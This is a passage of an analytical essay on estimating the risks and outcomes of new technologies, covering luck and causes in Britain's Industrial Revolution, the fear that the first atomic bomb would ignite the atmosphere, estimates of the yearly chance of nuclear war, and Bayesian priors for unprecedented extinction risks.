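Each X is a feature of the country, such as its wages or its scientific societies. Each b is the effect of that feature on the date, and e stands for everything else, including luck. The statistician could estimate these effects if there had been many independent industrial revolutions, but not from only one. Some features that historians admire in eighteenth-century England may even have delayed its success.

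Because luck plays a part, the country with worse prospects can come first. If France had a 1.5% chance each year of making the inventions and England had a 1% chance, England would still make them first about 40% of the time. Crafts compared this to a 1930s football match in which Walsall beat Arsenal 2–0 despite being the weaker team. Early luck can also build on itself, since one invention makes the next more likely, so England could have been well ahead in 1790 without having had the better chance in 1740.

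To show that the race was close, Crafts used figures compiled by the economic historian W. W. Rostow:

| | France 1700 | France 1780 | Britain 1700 | Britain 1780 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (millions) | 19.2 | 25.6 | 6.9 | 9.0 |
| Cotton used (million pounds) | 0.5 | 11 | 1.1 | 7.4 |
| Iron output (thousand tons) | 22 | 135 | 15 | 60 |
| Foreign trade (£ million) | 9 | 22 | 13 | 23 |
| Industrial output (1700 = 100) | 100 | 454 | 100 | 197 |
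| Income per person (1700 = 100) | 100 | 127 | 100 | 129 |

French industrial output more than quadrupled while Britain's roughly doubled, and income per person grew at almost the same rate in both countries. French inventors also came very close to inventing the spinning jenny at least twice, in the 1740s and 1750s. But Britain had a much smaller population. Per person, it used nearly twice as much cotton as France in 1780 and did about three times as much foreign trade, so the two countries were less evenly matched than they appear from their growth rates.

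Crafts also claimed that we can learn nothing from the result about the odds beforehand. This goes slightly too far, because a single result is still weak evidence. If a historian thinks England's chance of being first was equally likely to have been two-thirds or one-third, England's success should shift that judgment. Success is twice as probable if the chance was two-thirds, so Bayes' rule raises the probability of that view from 50% to 67%.

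### Wages, knowledge, coal and colonies

Many historians resisted the appeal to luck. David Landes, who credited the British with greater technical skill, was still debating the matter with Crafts in *Some further thoughts on accident in history* (1995). In *Exogenous or Endogenous Growth?* (1995), Crafts conceded that growth theorists could easily find more potential for growth in eighteenth-century Britain than in France, but still treated the major inventions as shocks from outside the economy. Crafts's *Industrialization* (2014) went further, calling Britain's early lead much easier to explain than its timing. Britain had coal, water power, secure property rights and plenty of skilled textile workers, but none of these had changed much just before the Industrial Revolution.

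The economic historian Robert Allen attributes Britain's lead to high wages and very cheap coal, which made a machine that used fuel to save labor worth more there than elsewhere. He estimates that buying a spinning jenny in the 1770s would have returned 38% a year in England and 2.5% in France, and would have lost money in India. An inventor had little reason to spend years on a machine that nobody nearby would buy.

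The calculation has weak points. Crafts notes that the jenny would have been profitable in France too if it had cost as little there as in England. It would also have been profitable at the wages English workers earned in 1650, more than a century before anyone built one, so high wages cannot explain why it was invented when it was. The historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute that spinning labor was expensive at all, because the women and children who did most of it earned very little.

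Joel Mokyr puts more weight on knowledge. He argues that the Enlightenment encouraged people to experiment, work on practical problems and publish what they learned, and that Britain had the craftsmen to make use of it. In *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’*, Mokyr (2021) estimates that the most skilled artisans made up only about 2% of the workforce. In the 1790s, the Englishman Henry Maudslay and a Frenchman named Senot both designed screw-cutting lathes. Maudslay became a celebrated engineer who trained others, but nobody built Senot's machine. Britain produced about 44% of the major inventions made between 1750 and 1825, far more than its share of Europe's population. Crafts objects that the effect of the Enlightenment itself is harder to measure, and Parliament was slow to adopt policies that Enlightenment thinkers would have favored.

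In *The Great Divergence* (2000), the historian Kenneth Pomeranz compared Britain with the Yangtze Delta, one of the richest parts of China, and found them similar until the late eighteenth century. Both were running short of land for food, fiber and fuel. Britain escaped this shortage because it had conveniently located coal and could import sugar, timber and cotton from the Americas. Pomeranz estimated that replacing the American cotton Britain used in 1830 with wool would have required over 23 million acres of pasture, more than all of Britain's farmland.

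Mokyr doubts that the profits of empire and slavery explain Britain's lead, because other European powers had colonies and slave trades and did not industrialize first. France's sugar islands were even more productive than Britain's. This is a good objection to the idea that slave-trade profits started the Industrial Revolution, but it weakens Pomeranz's argument less, because he is mainly concerned with how growth could continue once it had begun. If Pomeranz is right, Britain depended heavily on two strokes of luck, and without them its early inventions might have led to another rich farming economy that ran out of land.

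### Whether, when, where and for whom

These explanations often seem to conflict because they answer different questions. Allen and Mokyr mainly explain why industry began in Britain, not whether it would have begun at all. The evidence suggests that it would have, at least after about 1700. More than half of the major inventions came from outside Britain, and the steam engine drew on both British and Continental ideas. Mokyr still wonders whether industry would have appeared if the Spanish Armada had conquered England in 1588. Earlier civilizations such as Rome and Song China had long periods of wealth and invention without industrializing, so a prosperous farming society may never industrialize.

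Even if an industrial revolution was nearly certain, its date could have varied by decades. Suppose that from 1700 onward, the decisive inventions had a 3% chance of arriving each year. They would have had a 95% chance of arriving by 1800, but the middle half of the distribution of possible dates would have run from about 1709 to about 1746.

Where the Industrial Revolution began mattered a great deal to the people of Britain and France, but probably much less to whether humanity as a whole became richer. Who would gain from it was harder to foresee than any of this, even for people living through it.

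### What British workers gained

By Allen's estimates, output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Kishtainy reports that wages began to keep pace with productivity only after the middle of the 19th century. Charles Feinstein, another economic historian, allowed for unemployment and the number of children workers had to support, and found that working families' living standards improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Other historians use different price data and find faster growth, so the size of the gain is still disputed. Life expectancy in England stayed at roughly 40 years from the 1820s to the 1860s, partly because so many people were moving to unhealthy towns.

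Averages hide how much the worst-hit workers lost. When spinning machines made yarn cheap, many home spinners moved into weaving cloth by hand. The power loom then did the work of 10 to 20 hand weavers and created few new jobs. Knowable Magazine's *What happens to the weavers?* reports that hand weavers in the cotton industry earned an average of 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 pence in 1820. Prices also fell after the Napoleonic Wars, so the weavers' buying power fell less than these figures suggest, though still severely. Factory workers earned about 120 pence a week, and their real pay grew little between 1806 and 1835.

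Judging industry fairly also means considering what would have happened to wages without it. In the early eighteenth century, population growth above about 0.5% a year tended to push British wages down, according to Crafts. Population later grew by as much as 1.4% a year, yet average wages did not collapse. Workers who earned little more than their grandparents may therefore have earned a good deal more than they would have in an equally populous Britain without factories.

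David Ricardo, the leading economist of the day, told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labor. Two years later, he added a chapter to a new edition of *Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* admitting that he had been wrong and that machines could make workers redundant and leave them poorer. Anyone forecasting in 1780 had far less evidence, and could reasonably have expected workers to do very well or very badly.

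### Colonized and enslaved people

Outcomes varied even more outside Britain. The economic historian Paul Bairoch roughly estimated that between 1750 and 1880, China's share of world industrial output fell from 32.8% to 12.5% and India's from 24.5% to 2.8%, while Britain's rose from 1.9% to 22.9%. China's share fell mostly because other countries' output grew. On his figures, China's total output barely changed, while India's fell by about 70%. Cheap British cloth was a major cause of India's decline, although historians disagree about how much of the damage came from colonial rule and how much from the earlier collapse of the Mughal Empire.

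The growth of the cotton industry was a catastrophe for enslaved people in the American South. By the mid-nineteenth century, British mills bought most of their cotton from the United States. The American census counted about 700,000 enslaved people in 1790 and nearly four million in 1860. Owners and traders forced roughly a million enslaved people to move to the new cotton states, often separating them from their families.

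Cheap cotton did not require slavery, however. By 1880, after emancipation, American farmers, many of them poor sharecroppers, were growing more cotton than enslaved workers had grown in 1860. If American politics had gone differently, free workers could have grown the cotton for the spinning machines from the beginning. This is one of the clearest signs that different political choices could have changed whom industry harmed, even though industry would have arrived either way.

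### Could an Englishman in 1780 have made a difference?

People at the time may have had little leverage over any of this. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, Garfinkel (2018) asks what an Englishman in 1780 could have done to make industrialization go well in a way that would still matter today, and answers that it was probably not very much. To have leverage, this person would have needed to find something that could go either way, would then last for a very long time, and was foreseeably good or bad. Garfinkel makes the same point about the wheel, steel, the steam engine and electricity.

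In a later interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel extends the argument to farming and explains why competition matters so much. Someone in the Near East in 10,000 BC who foresaw that farming would lead to autocratic empires and more slavery would have achieved little by persuading one group not to farm. Farming supported many more people on the same land, so farmers could have expanded and taken that group's territory. Even a worldwide ban that lasted 5,000 years would only have postponed the outcome if somebody eventually planted crops. Similarly, countries that hesitated to industrialize became easier for industrial powers to colonize or bully.

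The British campaign against slavery is the best counterexample. In 1787, seven years after Garfinkel's date, twelve men formed a committee in London to end the slave trade. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 and voted in 1833 to end slavery in most of the empire. An Englishman in 1780 could have helped, and had every reason to think the result would be good.

Whether the campaign also changed the lasting outcome depends on what would have happened without it. If every industrial country would have given up slavery by 1900 anyway, the campaigners spared huge numbers of people from bondage but changed little in the long run. Slavery might not have ended by itself, though. The historian Seymour Drescher argued in *Econocide* (1977) that Britain's slave colonies were still thriving when Parliament banned the trade. In the twentieth century, Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used forced labor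 on a vast scale in industrial economies. So abolition probably had some lasting effect. But the campaigners were not trying to steer industry, so their success is only partial evidence against Garfinkel, who asked how someone could have made industrialization itself go better.

Political institutions are another possible exception, and Garfinkel gives the United States Constitution as an example. The framers wrote it in 1787, and Americans still live under it. Their choices clearly lasted, but few of them could have guessed how a constitution for a farming country would suit an industrial one. They also prevented Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808. Garfinkel thinks that such cases are rare, and that the choices behind the major religions are probably the best examples of lasting influence.

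Reforms within Britain are less convincing counterexamples. Manchester and other industrial towns gained seats in Parliament in 1832. The Factory Act of 1833 restricted child labor and provided for inspectors, and in the 1840s Parliament repealed the Corn Laws, which had kept food expensive. These reforms helped workers, but other industrial countries also later extended the vote and regulated factories, so the British reformers may mainly have sped up changes that were coming anyway.

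Korea gives stronger evidence that politics can shape the results of industry. The North and South shared a language and culture before 1945, and both could use modern technology afterwards. The South Korean central bank's estimates now put income per person in the South at more than twenty times that in the North, so people's lives in an industrial world could have gone very differently. But foreign armies and governments divided Korea some 165 years after the time of Garfinkel's imagined Englishman, who could not have foreseen or prevented it. Much of the power to shape the effects of industry came after his time and belonged to very few people.

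### How wide the range of outcomes was

Farming had a modest outcome spread for long-run prosperity. It fed many more people but left most of them about as poor as before, and where their health suffered, it sometimes took thousands of years to recover. Industry had a much wider spread, mostly on the upside. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that a country could eventually reach the limit of its riches, and Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that population would tend to outgrow the food supply. An informed person of that time could have expected a modest gain that population growth would soon cancel. Instead, income per person in Britain is now more than ten times what it was in 1780. The worst outcome to which such a person could have given a 1% chance was probably a long period of falling wages and famine, which would have been terrible but recoverable.

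Who gained and who lost could have varied more than any other outcome. British workers could have shared in growth from the start or become much poorer, and the cotton trade could have relied on paid workers instead of enslaving millions. For some peoples, the worst realistic outcome was the destruction of their society. Europeans had already destroyed societies in the Americas by 1780, so people at the time could recognize this danger.

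The spread of possible outcomes for human survival was very narrow. A failed harvest could destroy a village, and a new disease from livestock could kill a large part of a region's population, but early farmers had no means of killing everyone, and foragers still lived across most of the world. Early industry was hardly more dangerous to human survival. Garfinkel says in the interview that neither transition carried the kind of sudden, catastrophic safety risk that people now fear from AI. Burning coal was already changing the atmosphere, but nobody in 1780 knew that it could warm the planet, and the physics behind nuclear weapons was more than a century away. A careful observer at the time would have had almost no reason to worry that the new machines would end the human race, though good reason to worry about who would suffer from them.

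## Estimating how close nuclear weapons came to disaster

Nuclear weapons gave people the means to destroy civilization, but no state has used one in war since August 1945. Anyone estimating how likely a disaster was has to rely on near misses and on the odds that well-placed people gave. This evidence concerns the fear that the first bomb would ignite the atmosphere and the separate fear that governments would fight a nuclear war.

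### Could the first bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942 about eight physicists met in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. They were already considering a hydrogen bomb, in which the heat of an atomic explosion would ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Edward Teller asked what the same heat would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy if they collide hard enough. If this heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction might spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, went to warn his superior, Arthur Compton.

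Hans Bethe, an authority on fusion, checked the idea. Nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only at enormous temperatures, and air that hot quickly radiates its energy away. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies heat faster than the air loses it. In a 1991 interview, transcribed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled finding the reaction "just incredibly unlikely." After Bethe's check, Teller asked Emil Konopinski to study the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* (Scouras 2019), these calculations helped justify going ahead with Trinity, the first atomic bomb test, in July 1945.

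Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in August 1946 as Los Alamos report LA-602. They concluded that the air would always lose more energy than the reactions supplied, however hot it became. But they still saw a "distant possibility" that the air could burn in some less simple way, and they thought the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experiments made further work "highly desirable."

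The public heard a different version in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck reported a conversation with Compton in a magazine article. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. Horgan gives the threshold as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. When another physicist repeated Buck's figure in 1975, Bethe replied that Buck had misunderstood Compton, that there had never been any such probability, and that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible."

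If Compton did set a threshold of three in a million, it was less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths.

Bethe was right that physics left nothing to chance here. Whether air can burn in this way is a fixed fact, like whether 7,919 is a prime number. But someone who has worked out the answer in a hurry may still doubt it, and can reasonably express that doubt as a probability. For a person deciding whether to go ahead with the test,

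chance of disaster = (chance the calculation is right × chance of disaster if it is right) + (chance it is wrong × chance of disaster if it is wrong)

If the calculation is right, ignition is impossible and the first part is zero. Suppose there was a one in 1,000 chance of a serious mistake, and a 1% chance that the air would ignite given such a mistake. The chance of disaster would then be one in 100,000, more than three times Compton's reported threshold. The physicists had to be extremely confident in their work to get below that threshold.

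Their other predictions give some idea of how confident they should have been. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they expected an atomic bomb to ignite liquid deuterium very easily, which turned out to be very difficult. That mistake made fusion look more dangerous than it was, but in 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb underestimated its power. They expected a yield of about 6 megatons and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute almost nothing.

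An error of that size matters less if the safety margin is much larger. In 1979 two physicists at the Livermore laboratory calculated that igniting the oceans would require both about twenty times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb with a yield of 20 million megatons, which is 400,000 times that of the largest bomb ever tested.

The fear was therefore reasonable for a short time in 1942, but little of it remained by 1945. The Trinity test was poor evidence either way, since the world would almost certainly have survived even if the chance of ignition had been three in a million. The episode adds very little to the outcome spread of nuclear weapons. It does show how few people can hold the leverage over a new technology, because only a handful of scientists checked the risk and could have recommended stopping.

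### The odds of war over Cuba

No calculation could settle the danger of nuclear war in the same way, because that danger depended on what frightened people would do. The best-known case came in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President John F. Kennedy later told his aide Theodore Sorensen that he had put the odds of war at between one in three and even. In 1988, McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, put the risk at up to one in 100.

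Others close to Kennedy disagreed just as much. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, by the Stanford engineer Martin Hellman, quotes one adviser, Douglas Dillon, who saw no real risk of a nuclear exchange. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, remembered wondering whether he would live out the week. These judgments may not all refer to the same event, because Kennedy's odds were for war, and a war over Cuba could have started, and perhaps ended, without nuclear weapons.

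None of these men knew how many ways the crisis could have gone wrong. American ships dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. According to one crew member, the captain ordered the torpedo readied and another officer talked him out of using it. By other accounts, the submarine never came close to firing. If the crew member's story is true, Hellman thinks around 25% is a reasonable estimate of the chance of a nuclear launch, mainly because one of the two officers wanted to use the weapon. This is a very rough way to estimate a probability, and the estimate falls sharply if the story is wrong.

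The Americans also did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons. McNamara later said that Soviet troops would almost surely have used them against an invasion. Kennedy and most of his advisers at first favored air strikes followed by an invasion, and his staff prepared a speech announcing that the strikes had taken place. They kept the crisis secret for a week, which gave them time to change their minds and choose a naval blockade. Kennedy and a few other people therefore had far more leverage in that week than Garfinkel's imagined Englishman had over industry in 1780.

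Some analysts have tried to combine the participants' odds. *Reflections on the Risk Analysis of Nuclear War* (Baum, 2018) describes a 2013 study by Carl Lundgren that gave the Cuban crisis a 21.3% chance of causing nuclear war and the whole Cold War a 61% chance. The 21.3% equals the average of Bundy's 1% and the midpoint of Kennedy's range. Those two figures differ about fortyfold, and averaging them doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

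### Estimates of the risk per year

In 2008 Hellman estimated the yearly risk by breaking one route to war into four steps. Some event starts a confrontation, the confrontation grows into a crisis like the one over Cuba, somebody uses a nuclear weapon, and the fighting becomes a full-scale war. Hellman counted three possible starting events in 50 years, or 0.06 a year, and one of the three had become a major crisis. Nobody has any record of how often the last two steps happen, so he gave each of them a chance of between 10% and 50%:

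0.06 × 1/3 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0002, or 0.02% a year

0.06 × 1/3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.005, or 0.5% a year

This estimate covers only full-scale war between the United States and Russia that grows out of a crisis. Hellman calls it a lower bound because a war could also start in other ways. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, object that the first two numbers also needed ranges, since three events is a very small sample and there could easily have been one or five.

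Hellman later gave a broader estimate, to the nearest order of magnitude, of about 1% a year for a major nuclear war from any cause. A rate of 10% a year looks too high, because the world would have had only about a 0.1% chance of getting through the 66 years from 1955 without such a war. Hellman rejects 0.1% a year as too low. At that rate, the world could expect to go about a thousand years without a major nuclear war, but he thinks at least one of the roughly fifteen crises like the Cuban missile crisis in that time would probably end in nuclear war.

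That second argument works only if we accept Kennedy's estimate over Bundy's. If each crisis has a one in three chance of ending in nuclear war, the chance that at least one of fifteen does is over 99%. With Bundy's one in 100, it is 14%, and 0.1% a year no longer looks too low.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) studied a different route to nuclear war, in which the United States or Russia mistakes a false alarm for an attack and fires what it believes is a counterattack. The paper's model follows an alarm up the American chain of command. When a sensor picks up a possible missile, officers hold a first conference to examine it. They call a second if another type of sensor seems to confirm the signal, and a third, which includes the president, if they are highly confident that the attack is real. From 1977 to 1983 there were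 between 43 and 255 first conferences each year and either zero or two second conferences. No third conference is known to have taken place in the United States.

The model ran 10,000 times with different values for the uncertain steps. The median result was a 0.9% chance of war per year, the mean was 2%, and the middle 90% of results ranged from 0.02% to 7%. About half of the risk came from false alarms in calm periods. If leaders would never believe an alarm outside a crisis, the median falls to 0.3% and that range becomes 0.001% to 5%.

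The weakest part of the model is the last step, a leader's decision to launch. Barrett and colleagues knew of only one alarm that had reached a national leader, in 1995, when Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible missile. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, did not launch. The model starts by treating every launch probability as equally likely, so one alarm without a launch gives an average launch probability of one in three. That seems high for a decision to start a nuclear war. Barrett and colleagues say their method probably overstates some probabilities, but also that the model omits many ways the system could fail, so the total could still be too low.

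An earlier study used the same alarm records and estimated a much smaller danger. According to Baum, an analyst named Marsh calculated in 1985 that radar and satellites would both give false alarms within the flight time of one Soviet land-based missile about once in 20,000 years. Marsh assumed that the two systems fail independently and that commanders wait for both alarms before launching. Barrett and colleagues drop the second assumption for crises, when a single unresolved alarm might be enough.

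The model's results also suggest that governments could reduce the risk considerably. If both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, leaders would have longer to check an alarm, and the median risk in the model would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. Keeping both forces at a lower state of alert half the time would instead reduce it to 0.5%.

### What near misses can tell a forecaster

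Hellman uses the Concorde, a supersonic airliner that had no fatal crashes before July 2000, to explain how near misses can reveal risk. That month, a tire burst on the runway and ruptured a fuel tank, and the leaking fuel caught fire and brought the plane down. Concorde tires had been failing at least ten times as often as those of ordinary airliners, and more than a tenth of these failures had pierced a fuel tank. These failures were good reason to worry even when the crash record alone made the Concorde look perfectly safe.

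Baum and colleagues compiled a similar list of 60 incidents for nuclear weapons. One is the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. The other 59 include false alarms in 1979, when a technician loaded a training tape of a Soviet attack into a live American warning computer, and in 1980, when a faulty chip sent bomber crews to their planes. Baum and colleagues did not rate how close each incident came to war or give a total probability, because historians disagree too much. One group of researchers concluded in 2014 that many incidents had come very close, while the French analyst Bruno Tertrais argued in 2017 that none had since 1945.

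The disagreement greatly affects the total risk. If each of the 59 incidents had a 0.1% chance of causing a nuclear war, the chance that at least one would cause a war was about 6%. With 1% each it was 45%, and with 5% each it was 95%. The incidents cannot have been equally dangerous, and several of them happened during the same crisis. The list also overrepresents American cases, because the United States has released more records than other nuclear states.

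The political scientist Andrew Bennett argues that a more complete list of close calls would help set a lower bound on the risk, since governments have probably kept still others secret. Simon Beard, who researches human extinction at Cambridge, thinks near misses happen too regularly to be freak accidents, and that most came from ordinary human error. But Beard also observes that people have usually stayed calm and averted disaster. Each near miss is evidence both that something went wrong and that somebody caught it in time, so a long list might come from a dangerous system that was lucky or from one with frequent faults and good safeguards.

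### From one year to eighty

A small yearly risk adds up. If the chance of nuclear war is p in every year, the chance of at least one in 80 years, roughly the length of the nuclear age so far, is

1 − (1 − p)⁸⁰

| Estimate | What it covers | Risk per year | Risk over 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellman, 2008 | Full-scale US–Russian war that grows out of a crisis like Cuba | 0.02% to 0.5% | 1.6% to 33% |
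| Hellman, later estimate | Major nuclear war from any cause | About 1% | 55% |
| Barrett and colleagues, main case | US or Russian launch after a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) | 51% (1.6% to 99.7%) |
| Barrett and colleagues, calm periods safe | The same, but only during a crisis | 0.3% (0.001% to 5%) | 21% (0.08% to 98%) |

These figures are estimates of different risks. Barrett and colleagues leave out deliberate attacks, and a launch after a false alarm might not become a full-scale war. Still, their 0.9% for false alarms alone is almost as high as Hellman's 1% for all causes combined, so both can be right only if false alarms account for most of the danger.

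The highest estimates of the annual risk of nuclear war do not fit the record. Graves (2019) points out in *Time to Nuclear Armageddon* that a constant risk of 7% a year would have given a 99% chance of war in the 70 years after the first Soviet test. Barrett and colleagues similarly found that 37 years without an accidental war count against any average above about 8% a year. Lower estimates are much harder to rule out. At 1% a year, 80 years without nuclear war had a 45% chance of happening. Another problem with using the record is that only survivors can observe it.

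The formula also overstates the chance of war if p is uncertain and we average its possible values first. Suppose the true risk is equally likely to be 0.02% or 7% a year. The chance of war over 80 years is then the average of 1.6% and 99.7%, or about 51%. Averaging the yearly risks first gives 3.5% a year, and the formula then gives 94%. This is too high because the world has only one true risk, and if it is the low one, it stays low for all 80 years.

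The risk also changes from year to year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban crisis probably contained over a tenth of all the risk in 66 years. Suppose the risk was 0.1% in every year except 1962. If the Cuban crisis had a one in three chance of leading to nuclear war, the total risk over 80 years is 38%, but with Bundy's estimate of one in 100 it is under 9%. *Sixty Years After the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Hellman 2022) compares the risk before Russia's invasion of Ukraine to playing Russian roulette once every fifteen years, and the risk during the war to playing once a year. With one bullet in six chambers, the risk rises from about 1% a year to 17%.

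### Can anyone forecast a nuclear war?

Leaders act on such estimates whether or not they are reliable. In the fall of 2022, according to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence agencies estimated a 50% chance that Russia would use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukrainian forces surrounded its troops in Kherson. Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, later said that even a rise from 5% to 15% would have been extremely serious. This fear was one reason the United States was slow to send Ukraine long-range weapons.

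The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) tested how far experts agree. At three workshops in 2024, 36 specialists and skilled forecasters considered imaginary crises in 2029 between the United States and China, Russia or North Korea. Each crisis began with 25 deaths. The participants estimated the chance that it would then pass through five stages: another 100 deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, the adversary's use of a nuclear weapon in the region, American use of one, and a nuclear attack on a US state.

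For one of the crises with China, participants' estimates of the probability of an all-out war differed by a factor of about 10²⁰. If that crisis happened once every second, an all-out war would take 11 seconds on average by one participant's figures and over 2,000 times the present age of the universe by another's. Nuclear specialists were no more or less worried than the other forecasters.

Part of this gap comes from multiplying the probabilities of the five steps. A 10% chance for each step gives one in 100,000, and a 1% chance gives one in ten billion, so a tenfold disagreement about each step becomes a 100,000-fold disagreement about the result. The participants also disagreed about which steps a war would follow.

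By comparison, the yearly estimates look fairly close. Six single-figure estimates that Graves collected range from 0.1% to 1.4%, but they are not independent. Barrett and colleagues took their rate of crises from Hellman, and Lundgren relied on Kennedy and Bundy. As a result, much of the literature is an interpretation of one month in 1962. The Carnegie workshops suggest that people agree much less when they have to reason about unfamiliar crises.

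The workshops did produce some agreement on a more practical question. On average, the estimates implied a 40% to 45% chance that an adversary who put its nuclear forces on alert would do so before another 100 people had died. The Carnegie researchers concluded that preventing early alerts deserves more attention. Experts may agree on which step to prevent without agreeing on how likely a war is, so a forecast can be useful even when nobody trusts its final probability.

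### How bad a nuclear war would be

Early planners thought mainly about the direct damage. In 1967 McNamara wanted the United States to be able to destroy a third of the Soviet population, nearly 80 million people, even after suffering a surprise attack. More people might die later from hunger. Burning cities would send soot high into the atmosphere, where rain could not wash it out. The soot would block sunlight for years, reducing temperatures and rainfall and causing crops to fail. Scientists published the first study of this effect, called nuclear winter, in 1983.

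Researchers still disagree about how severe a nuclear winter would be. In later climate models, the cooling was less intense but lasted longer. A 2018 study with more detailed fire models found that less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. In 2013 the physician Ira Helfand estimated that even a war between India and Pakistan would put two billion people at risk of starvation. Baum points out that people at risk would not necessarily die, and that Helfand gave single figures for very uncertain quantities. In 2022 the climate scientist Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people. That estimate assumes an enormous amount of soot and an end to international food trade. According to Scouras, the US Defense Department left nuclear winter out of its planning.

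Even these numbers fall well short of extinction. Graves cites Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who believed that nuclear winter would kill 98% of humanity. That would leave about 160 million people, more than were alive for most of the time since farming began. Scouras sees no credible scenario in which humans do not survive to repopulate the Earth. A 2010 review of nuclear winter research also concluded that extinction was unlikely, partly because people in Australia and New Zealand would have a better chance of surviving. Other researchers are less certain, and Barrett and colleagues list extinction among the possible effects. In 2015 Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong estimated a 5% chance per century of a nuclear war that might end civilization for good, but only a 0.005% chance of one that actually would.

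Even if humanity survived, a war that killed billions could set civilization back by centuries, and nobody knows how well the survivors would rebuild. The physicists in Berkeley had discussed hydrogen bombs in 1942, and by the end of 1945 anyone could imagine two hostile countries owning thousands of them. An informed person at that time could not have predicted nuclear winter, but could reasonably have given the collapse of civilization a 1% chance.

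### Did nuclear weapons keep the peace?

Nuclear technology could also have good outcomes. The great powers fought two world wars in the 31 years before 1945 and have not fought one since. Supporters of nuclear deterrence argue that governments avoid major wars with one another because any such war might end in nuclear destruction. If this is right, nuclear weapons have saved many millions of lives. Nuclear power also raised hopes. In 1954 Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission, predicted electricity "too cheap to meter."

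The evidence that nuclear weapons deter war is weaker than it looks. In 2018 the Defense Department published a graph showing that wars had killed a smaller share of the world's population in the nuclear era than at any time since 1600. Scouras describes a reanalysis that could not reproduce the graph from its stated source and found that it grouped years in a misleading way. After corrections, the death rate since 1945 was similar to that of many earlier periods. Quiet periods have usually followed major wars, so some of the peace since 1945 might have happened without nuclear weapons.

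Deterrence also makes the danger harder to reduce. Smaller arsenals would probably make a nuclear war less deadly, but they might also make one more likely if governments feared it less. Baum observes that supporters of rapid disarmament talk about how severe a war would be, while opponents talk about how often wars would happen, so both could be right. Baum once concluded that the world would be safer without nuclear weapons, but by 2018 was no longer convinced by the calculation behind that view.

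A rough calculation shows how much the answer depends on the yearly chance of nuclear war. The Second World War killed about 3% of the world's population. Suppose nuclear weapons prevent a war like it every 50 years. They would then save an average of 0.06% of the population each year. If a nuclear war would kill 30% of people, the weapons take as many lives on average as they save when the chance of such a war is 0.2% a year. At Hellman's lowest figure of 0.02%, they save ten times as many lives as they take. If the 0.9% median for a launch caused by a false alarm is right, and such a launch would lead to a war of this size, they take more than four times as many lives as they save.

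## Estimating the chance of a disaster that has never happened

No invention has caused human extinction, so dividing the number of extinctions by the number of inventions gives a base rate of zero. That estimate would be the same after one dangerous invention as after a hundred, although surviving a hundred is clearly more reassuring. ÓhÉigeartaigh points out in *Extinction of the human species* that anything capable of killing everyone has either been very unlikely in the past or has no precedent, so any estimate is deeply uncertain. Forecasters can study near misses with nuclear weapons, but for most other inventions that once looked threatening, the main evidence is that humanity has survived so far.

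### From zero disasters to a percentage

Suppose that every threatening invention has the same unknown chance, p, of causing extinction. Before looking at the record, the forecaster needs a prior that spreads belief over every value p could have, from 0 to 1. A common choice is the Jeffreys prior, which comes from the British statistician Harold Jeffreys. It gives each value of p a weight proportional to

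p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(−1/2)

This prior gives the most weight to probabilities near 0 and near 1, so it suits someone who suspects that such inventions are either nearly always safe or nearly always fatal. Statisticians like it because it leads to the same conclusions whether they work with probabilities, odds or some other scale.

If the risk is p, the chance of surviving n inventions in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Multiplying the prior by this chance, as Bayes' rule requires, gives the new weights

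p^(−1/2) × (1 − p)^(n − 1/2)

These weights form a beta distribution, a standard curve with weights p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1) and an average of a/(a + b). Here a is 1/2 and b is n + 1/2. The chance that the next threatening invention causes extinction is the average value of p:

(1/2) / (n + 1) = 1 / (2n + 2)

After ten threatening inventions without an extinction, that is 1/22, or 4.5%.

Pierre-Simon Laplace started by treating every value of p as equally likely. In that case a is 1 and b is n + 1, so the estimate is 1/(n + 2), or 8.3% after ten inventions. The record doesn't show which prior is better. Both imply a 50% chance that the first threatening invention causes extinction, a far more pessimistic estimate than most people would give.

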